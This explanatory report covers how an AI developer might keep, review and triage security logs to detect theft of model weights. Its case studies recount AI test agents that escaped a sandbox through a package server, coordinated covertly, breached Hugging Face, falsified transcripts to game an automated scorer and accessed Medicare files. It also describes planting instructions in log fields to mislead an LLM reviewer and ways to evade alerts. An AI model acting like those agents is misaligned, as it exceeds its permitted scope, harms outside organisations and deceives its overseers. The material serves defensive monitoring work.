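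Keeping logs for a year may not be long enough for an AI developer. ASD's ACSC notes that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and by then a one-year log would no longer cover the initial intrusion. A developer can afford to keep its most important logs longer. The following estimate assumes a company of 1,000 people and uses invented but plausible log volumes.

| Log | Records a day | Bytes per record | Gigabytes a day |
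|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Cloud administration and permissions | 800,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Weight storage | 4 million | 1,000 | 4 |
| Cluster and SSH | 10 million | 500 | 5 |
| Outbound traffic | 200 million | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 215 million | | 50 |

Keeping all the logs for a year takes about 18 terabytes before compression, and outbound traffic accounts for four fifths of that. The other logs would take about 30 months to fill 9 terabytes, which the full set fills in six months. The developer could therefore keep the smaller logs for 30 months and most traffic records for 12, but keep traffic records from machines that can reach the weights for longer.

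Keeping logs searchable in a SIEM costs more than archiving them. Assuming the supplier charges $2 per gigabyte taken in, sending it every log costs $36,500 a year. Assuming archive storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, holding a full year's logs costs about $4,400 a year. A gap of this kind explains why CISA's guide, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026), calls it "often unnecessary and unsustainable" to keep all records in expensive long-term storage.

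Help Net Security reports that CISA also warns against keeping the only lasting copy of the records in the SIEM, because the SIEM can strip out details when it processes incoming data. A developer might send the SIEM hourly traffic totals for each machine and keep the original records in write-once storage. CISA's guide likewise treats summaries by AI systems as derived data that should stay linked to the original records.

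### The privacy of staff

These logs also show when people start work, which documents they open and, if the company records web traffic, what they read online. The 2021 memo covers full web addresses and the content of some requests, which is much more than an AI developer needs to record. A reviewer investigating a theft of weights needs to know that an engineer opened a file and how large it was, but seldom needs the text of the engineer's messages. Recording less also reduces the harm if an intruder steals the log. Typed SSH commands are a difficult case because they are valuable evidence but sometimes contain passwords.

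Laws on monitoring employees differ between countries. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to get legal advice on what they may log from personally owned phones, since the law may restrict recording a phone's location, for example. It adds that privacy laws may affect logging choices depending on where the cloud provider's servers are. A developer with offices in several countries needs legal advice before it turns on write-once storage, because it can't easily delete records it should not have made.

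The company can reduce the problem by logging an account number instead of a name and keeping the list that connects the two elsewhere. Looking up a name would require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the system would log the lookup. Deleting old entries from the list makes old records harder to connect to a person, though someone's working pattern may still identify them. The company should also tell staff what it records and rule out using the logs to measure their productivity. Otherwise engineers have a reason to work around the logged systems, and nobody will be able to trace the copies of weights they make elsewhere.

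## Reading the logs and deciding what deserves attention

The 1,000-person developer in the previous section collects about 215 million log records a day. No team can read them all, so someone has to decide which records people read, which ones software searches, and who acts on the results. The PCI Security Standards Council sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards. Its guidance, *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016), compares unreviewed logs to "fortress walls without watchmen" and notes that many companies decide active monitoring isn't worth its cost.

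### Making review a job

An instruction such as "the security team reviews the logs" lets everyone assume that a colleague has done it. The developer should name one owner for log review, and a deputy to cover holidays and illness. The owner doesn't have to do every review but is accountable for making sure each one happens.

Reviewers shouldn't check the logs of their own access. Tarleton State University's *AU-6*, a local version of a US government control, assigns routine log review to each system's custodians, who report suspicious activity to the system's owner or the chief information security officer. Custodians know what normal use looks like, which helps them recognise an outsider. But an AI developer that copied this rule could end up with cluster administrators reviewing their own activity. In a small laboratory where everyone can access the model weights, two people can review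 each other's logs.

Every item on the reviewer's list needs a written outcome, with a name and a time. An item without a written outcome counts as unreviewed. These records also let the owner check the reviewer's work.

The reviewer needs the authority to suspend an account and end its sessions without waiting for a manager. An engineer suspended by mistake loses a few hours of work, while an hour's delay could be long enough for an attacker to copy a large model out of the network. Stopping a training run is more expensive, so the company should agree in advance who may do it. The reviewer could instead cut the job's outgoing connections and leave it running.

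A schedule might look like this:

| Task | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts | On-call responder | At any hour, within 15 minutes |
| Reads of model weights | Named reviewer | Every day, including weekends |
| New keys, devices and permissions | Named reviewer | Daily for accounts that can reach weights, weekly for others |
| The reviewer's own access | Deputy | Weekly |
| Which alert rules found anything real | Owner | Monthly |

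### PCI DSS requirement 10.4 and NIST control AU-6

Under requirement 10.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, companies that handle payment cards must review all security events at least once a day, including holidays. The same applies to the logs of critical systems, security systems and any system that handles card data. Companies can review other logs less often, at an interval they justify in a risk analysis. Stanford University's *Security Logs & Events Policy* is stricter and calls for authorised staff to review all system components daily.

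Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for these reviews, because even one or two systems can produce enough log data to make manual review difficult. They must also follow up the anomalies they find. The council advises them to decide how to record reviews, how to rank and escalate anomalies, and who investigates. Assessors interview staff, watch the process and read documented results, so a written policy alone isn't enough.

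An AI developer could adopt most of requirement 10.4 by replacing "card data" with "model weights". The daily limit is generous for weights, though, because a stolen model can't be cancelled like a stolen card number. Even for card data, the PCI Security Standards Council wants review as close to real time as possible and describes the 24-hour limit as an allowance for less capable organisations. It also expects companies to have people available around the clock to respond to alerts.

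NIST's control AU-6 leaves more to the organisation. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, published by the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces its text. The organisation decides how often it reviews logs, which activity counts as unusual and who receives the findings. It must also adjust the level of review when credible information, for example from the police or an intelligence service, changes the risk. An AI developer might fill in the blanks like this:

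- Review every read of model weights daily, looking for reads without an approved task.
- Report findings to the head of security.
- Review twice a day for a month after a credible warning, such as a phishing campaign against another AI developer.

AU-6 sets no minimum frequency, so a company could choose to review its logs quarterly. An enhancement to the control connects log review to other processes such as incident response, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it for systems at the moderate and high levels. Without this connection, a reviewer who finds an intruder may have nobody to report it to.

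### One morning's review of weight access

Suppose staff and programs made 150 separate reads of model weights yesterday. The logs contain many more records than that, because a job may read one checkpoint in a hundred parts. A script therefore groups the records by session and model. It also adds reads from the cluster's own disks and copies of whole disks, which don't appear in the storage log. The reviewer then works through the list:

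1. Match each read to an approved task. The task should name the account, the model, the destination machines and the dates. Someone other than the requester must have approved it, or an intruder could write their own permission. The script can suggest matches for the reviewer to confirm.
2. Compare the size and destination with the task. An evaluation of one checkpoint doesn't explain reads of six. The reviewer also checks the traffic log for large transfers out of the machine that received the file.
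3. Ask the user about every read without a match. The reviewer should phone the number in the personnel record, since an intruder may control the user's mail and chat. "What were you running last night?" is a better question than "Was that your evaluation of atlas-3?", which gives a dishonest user a ready-made answer.
4. Confirm the answer with a manager or a job record, because an insider can lie.
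5. Escalate anything that remains unexplained. If the user denies the read, or nobody can reach them within an hour, the reviewer suspends the account and calls the incident response team.
6. Write down the outcome.

Four invented items show how this might go:

| Read | What the reviewer finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A training job reads 2 terabytes of its own checkpoint after a crash | The job and destination match an approved task | Approved |
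| An engineer reads 40 gigabytes of atlas-3 at 16:20 | No task. The engineer says a test moved forward a day, and the team leader confirms it | Explained; the team leader corrects the task |
| A backup account reads all of atlas-2 | The backup has approval, but the data went to an unknown machine | Escalated; account suspended |
| eval-agent-17, acting for j.meyer, reads 20 gigabytes of atlas-3 at 02:14 | No task. Meyer says the agent's work ended at midnight | Escalated; agent's credential suspended |

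At an average of one minute each, 150 reads take two and a half hours. If a dozen of them need another ten minutes each for phone calls, the total rises to four and a half hours, which one person can manage every day.

The review can miss a theft hidden inside an approved task, such as an evaluation in which the machine sends out the file it was supposed to test. Comparing the size and destination of transfers gives some protection, but only if the traffic log covers that machine. A daily review will also find most fast thefts too late to stop them, so the developer still needs alerts.

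### Why software can't simply check everything

Software can examine every event and alert a person to the suspicious ones. The difficulty is the base rate, the proportion of events that are malicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people.

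The same formula applies to alerts:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the proportion of malicious events the software detects, and f is the proportion of harmless events that set off a false alarm.

Suppose a developer's software checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. The software would then produce about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones each day. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the day's alerts need about 168 hours of work, or 21 people working eight hours each.

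| | Software, 0.1% false alarms | Software, 0.001% false alarms | Review of weight reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items for a person to examine | 1,010 | 20 | 150 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1% | About 50% | Not applicable |
| Minutes per item | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Hours of work a day | 168 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Better detection barely changes the result, because even perfect detection would add only one alert every ten days on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its current level removes 990 alerts a day.

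Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a system with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If software caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on about one in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alerts would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Faster software doesn't change this calculation, though the detectors he compared are now more than 25 years old.

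The example is too pessimistic in one respect. The ten malicious events may all belong to one intrusion, in which case an analyst needs to recognise only one of them. An analyst who opens 48 of the 1,010 alerts at random during an eight-hour day has about a 39% chance of opening at least one real alert.

The example is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes an intrusion every day. If an intrusion happens on one day a year, even the better software produces about 3,650 false alerts over the year and 10 real ones, which all come on the day of the intrusion and make up half of that day's alerts.

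The reviewer of weight reads also sees only innocent activity on most mornings, but has an easier question to answer. They can look up whether a read has an approved task, whereas deciding whether an event "looks suspicious" requires an investigation. The drawback is that this review leaves out nearly everything else, including the mail and documents that contain research secrets, so software has to cover those.

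### Fixed rules

A fixed rule specifies in advance what deserves attention. For example, software could raise an alert when an account reads model weights within a day of registering a new passkey. Requiring both events reduces false alarms, because each may be harmless alone. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a database administrator's successful login, which is routine unless five failed attempts came just before it.

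The passkey rule will still produce a false alarm when an engineer replaces a lost key and goes back to work. It will also miss every intruder who doesn't register a passkey. Someone who knows that alerts start at 100 gigabytes can take 90 at a time, so the developer also needs a rule for the weekly total.

Axelsson writes that a more general detection rule catches more variations of an attack but also raises more false alarms. In a test programme for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the detection rates of rule-based systems fell sharply for attacks that were new to them.

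### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for an account or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch attacks that no rule covers, including an insider's misuse of valid access. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests starting with about two weeks of data. Useful measures include the amount of data each machine sends, failed logins per person and logins outside working hours.

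Two weeks may not be enough at an AI developer, where the work changes with each project. Software can flag a new training run or model release as an attack if its data contains no earlier example. Machine accounts that repeat a single task should be easier to model than researchers, so they are a sensible place to start.

An intruder who increases downloads slowly may also train the software to treat large downloads as normal. If an intruder was already inside during the first two weeks of learning, their activity becomes part of the baseline. Axelsson found that the anomaly detectors he compared produced at least ten times as many false alarms as his example allowed.

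### Canary files

A canary file is a decoy that no honest user has a reason to open. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes one made from a model file in the Pickle format, which can run code when a program loads it. NVIDIA's engineers add a hidden instruction that looks up a unique internet address, then leave the file in a private storage folder. If a thief loads the model, the lookup alerts the security team.

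NVIDIA expects few false positives from well-placed canaries but gives no measurements. A low rate is plausible because legitimate work almost never touches these files. The alert may come late, however, because the thief may not load the decoy until long after copying it and everything else in the folder. If the thief loads it on a machine without internet access, no alert arrives. The design also depends on a file format that can run code, and NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors.

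A simpler version raises an alert whenever the storage log shows a read of the decoy. It works with every format and triggers as the copying starts, but backup software, virus scanners and AI agents that index folders can also trigger it. If the developer exempts the backup account, an intruder who steals that account can copy the decoy without raising an alert.

Neither kind of canary catches a thief who already knows which file they want. Insiders are most likely to know, so the developer should tell as few people as possible where the decoys are.

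### Alert fatigue

People stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also repeats old advice that burglars should attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Similarly, a network intruder could set off a noisy rule every day for a week so that reviewers ignore it when the theft begins.

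*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a triage system made of several AI agents, reports that security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites a 2022 study in which false positives approached 99%, and industry reports from 2022 and 2023 that put them at 40 to 45%. The gap may come partly from different definitions. If a rule correctly detects an unusual login that turns out to be an engineer on holiday, one survey may count the alert as a false positive and another may not.

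The PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to create alerts only for events that need a response. The monthly check in the schedule above can enforce this. If a rule has produced 200 alerts and no real finding, the owner should narrow it or move its results to a weekly report. The owner should be slower to remove a rule for something rare and disastrous, such as someone turning off the weight storage log, because a long run without real findings is what they hope for.

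### Language models as triage analysts

Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. Results from recent tests of language models on triage have varied widely.

The most favourable result comes from Microsoft's trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails staff have reported as phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and that the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. The gain came partly from the agent putting the queue in a better order and partly from its explanations.

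The randomised design makes this better evidence than most vendors offer, although Microsoft has an interest in the outcome. Analysts also didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. In log review, accepting a wrong verdict of "harmless" would be more dangerous, since analysts may never look at that alert again.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on two sets of alerts, one with 50 real and 50 false, the other with 5 real and 30 false. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alerts and did well on the real ones, while less capable models did worse. These sets are too small to show how a model would handle a full day's alerts. Even a model that recognised all 80 false alerts could still mistake nearly 4% of false alerts for real ones over the long run, causing almost 40 needless investigations per thousand.

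*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task than *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, which supplied a selected piece of evidence with each alert. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time and had to decide what else to search for before closing or escalating it.

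Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest, in which the model ran a few searches and then made a decision, was the most successful, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The least successful missed 70.2%.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. With a method called ReAct, in which each result guides the next search, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them, or 18.4%, came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole set, so the empty searches were almost no evidence that an alert was safe to close.

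Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into mistakes. The model usually reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. One AI agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. Another sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides or asks for more searches, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the five methods did. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It passed 18.4% of all alerts to a person, and only about a dozen of those were harmless.

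That result probably overstates how well AIDA would work elsewhere, because Tsegai and colleagues tested it on the same alerts whose failures had guided its design. The attack also looked little like model theft. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from someone scanning web servers and only two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes with the simpler methods.

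The lesson about empty searches also applies to human reviewers. A finding of "no outgoing transfer" is evidence only if the traffic log was working at the time and covered the right machine.

### What to automate and what to leave to a person

Only automation can examine millions of events, and it also responds faster in an emergency. An on-call responder may need 15 minutes to reach a computer, while software can suspend a credential within seconds. Automation also applies the same checks on nights and weekends as during working hours.

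A person can phone an engineer about an alert and judge whether the explanation makes sense. Somebody also has to answer for the decision to lock a senior researcher out during a release or let a strange download continue. If a program takes over that responsibility, staff may assume that any alert it closes was harmless.

Using a language model to review logs adds a risk, because an intruder can write some of the text the model reads. For example, an intruder could put instructions to close the alert in the program name field of a storage record. A model that reviews the actions of an AI agent built on the same model may also share the agent's faults. A language model reviewer should therefore receive log text only as data, be unable to change the logs, and not make the final decision about an agent built on the same model.

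A developer can let software suspend an account after a few kinds of unmistakable event, such as a read of a canary file. For other alerts, a language model can collect the related records, rank the alerts and escalate any it can't explain. It might also close routine alerts about ordinary accounts. A person should judge every unmatched read of model weights, since there are few enough for one person to handle.

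Someone should also recheck a sample of the alerts that the model closes, but a small random sample will probably miss the mistakes. AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts and was wrong on seven of them. A reviewer who picked 50 at random would have about a 30% chance of including at least one mistake. It makes more sense to start with alerts that the model closed after searches that returned nothing, and with alerts about accounts that can reach the weights.

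## Learning from intrusions that were discovered late

Good log review should shorten dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median dwell time in the attacks it investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false names.

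Someone stealing model weights would probably try to stay hidden, as a spy would, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. But even 14 days is far too long, because an intruder using the 10-gigabit connection from the earlier example could move 4.5 terabytes of weights more than 300 times in that period.

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, outsiders told the victims in about 40%. Victims may be worse at detecting intrusions than these figures suggest, because Mandiant can't count intrusions that nobody has found.

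Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden remote-access program, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Mandiant warns that a company with the usual 90 days of logs can't find out how such an intruder first got in. In other intrusions, one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another. The median time between the break-in and the handoff is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, so Mandiant advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

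### The State Department's mail alert in 2023

In 2023, the US State Department detected an intrusion into its email that Microsoft, which hosted the email, had missed. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major cyber incidents.

Storm-0558, an espionage group linked to China, obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use this key to forge tokens for almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The group didn't need to sign in to any account, so giving staff hardware security keys would have made no difference.

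The first known access to any mailbox was on 15 May 2023. Earlier access may have gone unrecorded, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. By 13 June the group was reading State Department mail. The department's security team noticed unusual access on 15 June. The next day, a rule the team had written itself, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and the team contacted Microsoft.

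The rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, used a log that records access to items in a mailbox. Over three years, the team had learned which applications normally opened the department's mail and how they behaved, and it wrote rules to flag anything else. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and the activity in June could have been normal. The team rated it a moderate event but still investigated.

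An AI developer could write a similar rule for weight storage, listing the accounts and machines that normally read each model and raising an alert when any other account or machine reads it. CISA, which helped with the investigation, concluded that the intruders couldn't have read the mail without creating entries in the mail log. The harmless test reads described earlier would show whether a log of weight reads is as complete.

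Microsoft then reserved this log for its more expensive licence, which few if any victims besides the State Department had. Even having the log wasn't enough, since the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed its many entries in detail.

The US Commerce Department learned of the intrusion only when Microsoft told it on 23 June. Microsoft first said that the group had entered Commerce's mail on 21 June, but records it supplied later moved the date back to 6 June. Commerce didn't have the premium licence, so it had no detailed log to review. Microsoft turned on that log after the discovery, but it couldn't recover earlier events. Microsoft did hold some records of the access but didn't recognise the intrusion until the State Department called.

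Even after they were detected, the intruders opened six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, because only Microsoft could cancel the signing key. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft cancelled it on 24 June, nine days after the first detection. By then the group had reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people's personal accounts, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. An AI developer that keeps weights with a cloud company should know in advance whom to call there at night and which kinds of access it can't shut off itself.

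After cancelling the key, Microsoft treated every further attempt to use it as hostile, which helped it work out how far the intruders had reached. A developer can do the same by logging failed attempts to use cancelled credentials.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft considered 46 explanations and suspects an intrusion through an engineer's device in 2021, but it has no specific evidence and no log of the theft. If that theory is right, the group held the key for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft learned of the theft because the group used the key on Microsoft's own service. If a thief ran stolen model weights privately, the developer would not get this second chance to detect the theft.

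The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys, analyse those logs continuously, and keep them for at least two years after a key expires. For some valuable logs, it suggested ten years or more. Like CISA, it wanted customers to receive access logs, kept for at least six months, at no extra charge. CIO Dive reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to stop charging for the enhanced logs.

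AI developers would benefit directly from another of the Board's recommendations, that services record every token they issue so they can reject any token that isn't in their records. The daily review of weight reads could similarly compare the sessions that read the weights with the sign-ins and jobs that should have started them.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

A company can also receive alerts and fail to act on them, as the American retailer Target did during an intrusion in 2013. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

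OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, which they began using to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet.

The earliest file that OpenAI has found from an agent on this server dates from 20 April. Staff or monitoring tools then noticed something wrong on three occasions before the attack:

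| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no immediate action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
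| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, after the attack | A security tool raised an alert about unusual requests to identity services | Responders began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

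The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The June alert had come two weeks earlier and was correct. People investigated it and found the source but let the test continue. Responders had also found the message board in June, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The June decision was easier to defend at the time, because a test of hacking ability is expected to set off security alerts. But the test permitted the agents to attack only certain targets, which did not include OpenAI's internal network. Because activity during an approved task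 can still exceed what was approved, the daily review of weight reads compares each read with the limits of its task.

Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time the agents read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The 15-minute target for urgent alerts in the previous section would have left the agents much less time, if the responder also had permission to stop the tests.

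Hugging Face knew it had suffered an intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

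### Over 70,000 messages

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared over 70,000 messages and files on a message board between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

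The agents set up this second board after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. Like the first, it was on a machine that OpenAI ran. The record of the attack therefore began nearly three days before the attack and existed while it was happening. OpenAI reports no sign that anyone read the second board before 19 July, though it doesn't say outright that nobody did.

Reading all the messages promptly would have been difficult. They averaged about 14,000 a day, and even METR's team had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. But a reviewer would have had reason to investigate even without understanding the messages, because agents were making thousands of new entries on a package server, which exists to supply software.

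The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had solved their tasks. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the two findings may concern different records. Either way, agents' transcripts need the same separate storage as other logs.

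METR's findings are good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they don't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover how OpenAI responded or what it planned to fix. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

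OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys similar to canary files, and the same minimum level of monitoring across its research systems. It has also expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before and between its actions. Software checks this text and the agent's actions together for signs of cheating, stealing data or evading safeguards. OpenAI previously focused this monitoring on internal coding work, and now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

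The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. In June, on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to prove it was safe.

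This rule will be disruptive if false alarms are common, as the base-rate calculation shows. OpenAI limits the disruption by reserving the rule for the most serious alerts. It is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and working on a way to end a test automatically if the people paged don't answer.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this same incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different one. The page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received a correct alert two weeks before the attack.

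### The Medicare files and Anthropic's disclosures

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing past training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agent had accessed no personal health records.

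Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the access. The email went to a publicly listed address, and officials didn't see it until the next day, during a daily check of the inbox.

Since OpenAI found the access by reviewing old incidents, its own records must have contained the evidence for weeks before anyone recognised it. It's less clear whether Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had a log that nobody read or had no useful log. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but that doesn't establish which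 was the case.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. It now promises to tell affected organisations immediately, even with incomplete information, and to monitor its models more closely during training. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company says its models are helping it examine about 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day. That volume of data is over 2,700 times the 18 terabytes of logs that the 1,000-person developer in the earlier example collects in a year. OpenAI has so far informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

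Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own agents had breached outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The public learned of the oldest one three to four months after it happened, although Anthropic may have known sooner. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites, though it could only have found cases that appeared in the records it searched.

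A developer should also prepare to receive such warnings. The Board found that some victims of Storm-0558 never saw Microsoft's notices, and others took them for spam or phishing. Someone should monitor the developer's public security address at all hours and check any warning by calling the sender's organisation on a number found independently of the message. A developer that has to warn someone else should phone as well as write.

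### Accidental breaches and deliberate theft

In the table, "first reading" means the first time anyone recognised a sign of that particular intrusion.

| Case | First known access | First record | First reading | Response | Did a record go unread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department mail | 13 June 2023 | At the time of access | 15 June | Call to Microsoft on 16 June | No, the team read it within days |
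| Commerce Department mail | 6 June 2023 | At the time, in Microsoft's records | Between 16 and 23 June, at Microsoft | Notice to Commerce on 23 June | Commerce had no detailed log; Microsoft had records but missed the signs |
| Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 8 July, on the second message board | 19 July | OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July | Probably, for about 11 days |
| Medicare files, as seen by OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | At the time of access | By 12 August | Email to Australia on 10 September | Yes, for at least six weeks |

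In all four cases, some record existed before anyone responded, but the organisation that needed it didn't always have it. Commerce needed Microsoft's records, and Hugging Face and OpenAI could confirm what had happened only by comparing their records with each other. Reviewing records more carefully would have helped only the victims that had them.

The 2026 incidents were also easier to investigate than theft by a person. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning and stop them at the source, whereas a human intruder works from a machine the developer can't inspect and leaves no written explanation of each step. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, but a spy has good reason to deceive them. The agents were also noisy, and their activity made the package server fail.

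Their aims were also different. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find the answers to their test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Neither found that the agents set out to steal OpenAI's model weights.

In other respects, agents are harder to catch than people. They start with valid credentials and a legitimate task, so their sign-ins look normal and a reviewer can easily assume their activity is innocent. Hundreds can work at once and share what they find. At Hugging Face, agents went from running their first command on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, less than the time between two daily reviews.

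## Adding controls that stop a theft the log would only report

More frequent log reviews would give intruders like the agents at Hugging Face less time, but reviewers would still see each access only after it had begun, because a storage service writes the log record as it releases the data or shortly afterwards. This delay matters less when the company can undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but the company can't recall a copied model.

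Reviewers can still interrupt a theft if the copying takes long enough for them to respond. Otherwise, the developer needs controls that stop the data from leaving or slow its transfer.

### How long it takes to copy one terabyte

Reviewers can stop a copy before it finishes only if:

time to notice + time to respond < size of the weights ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can leave the network. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to move a terabyte of weights.

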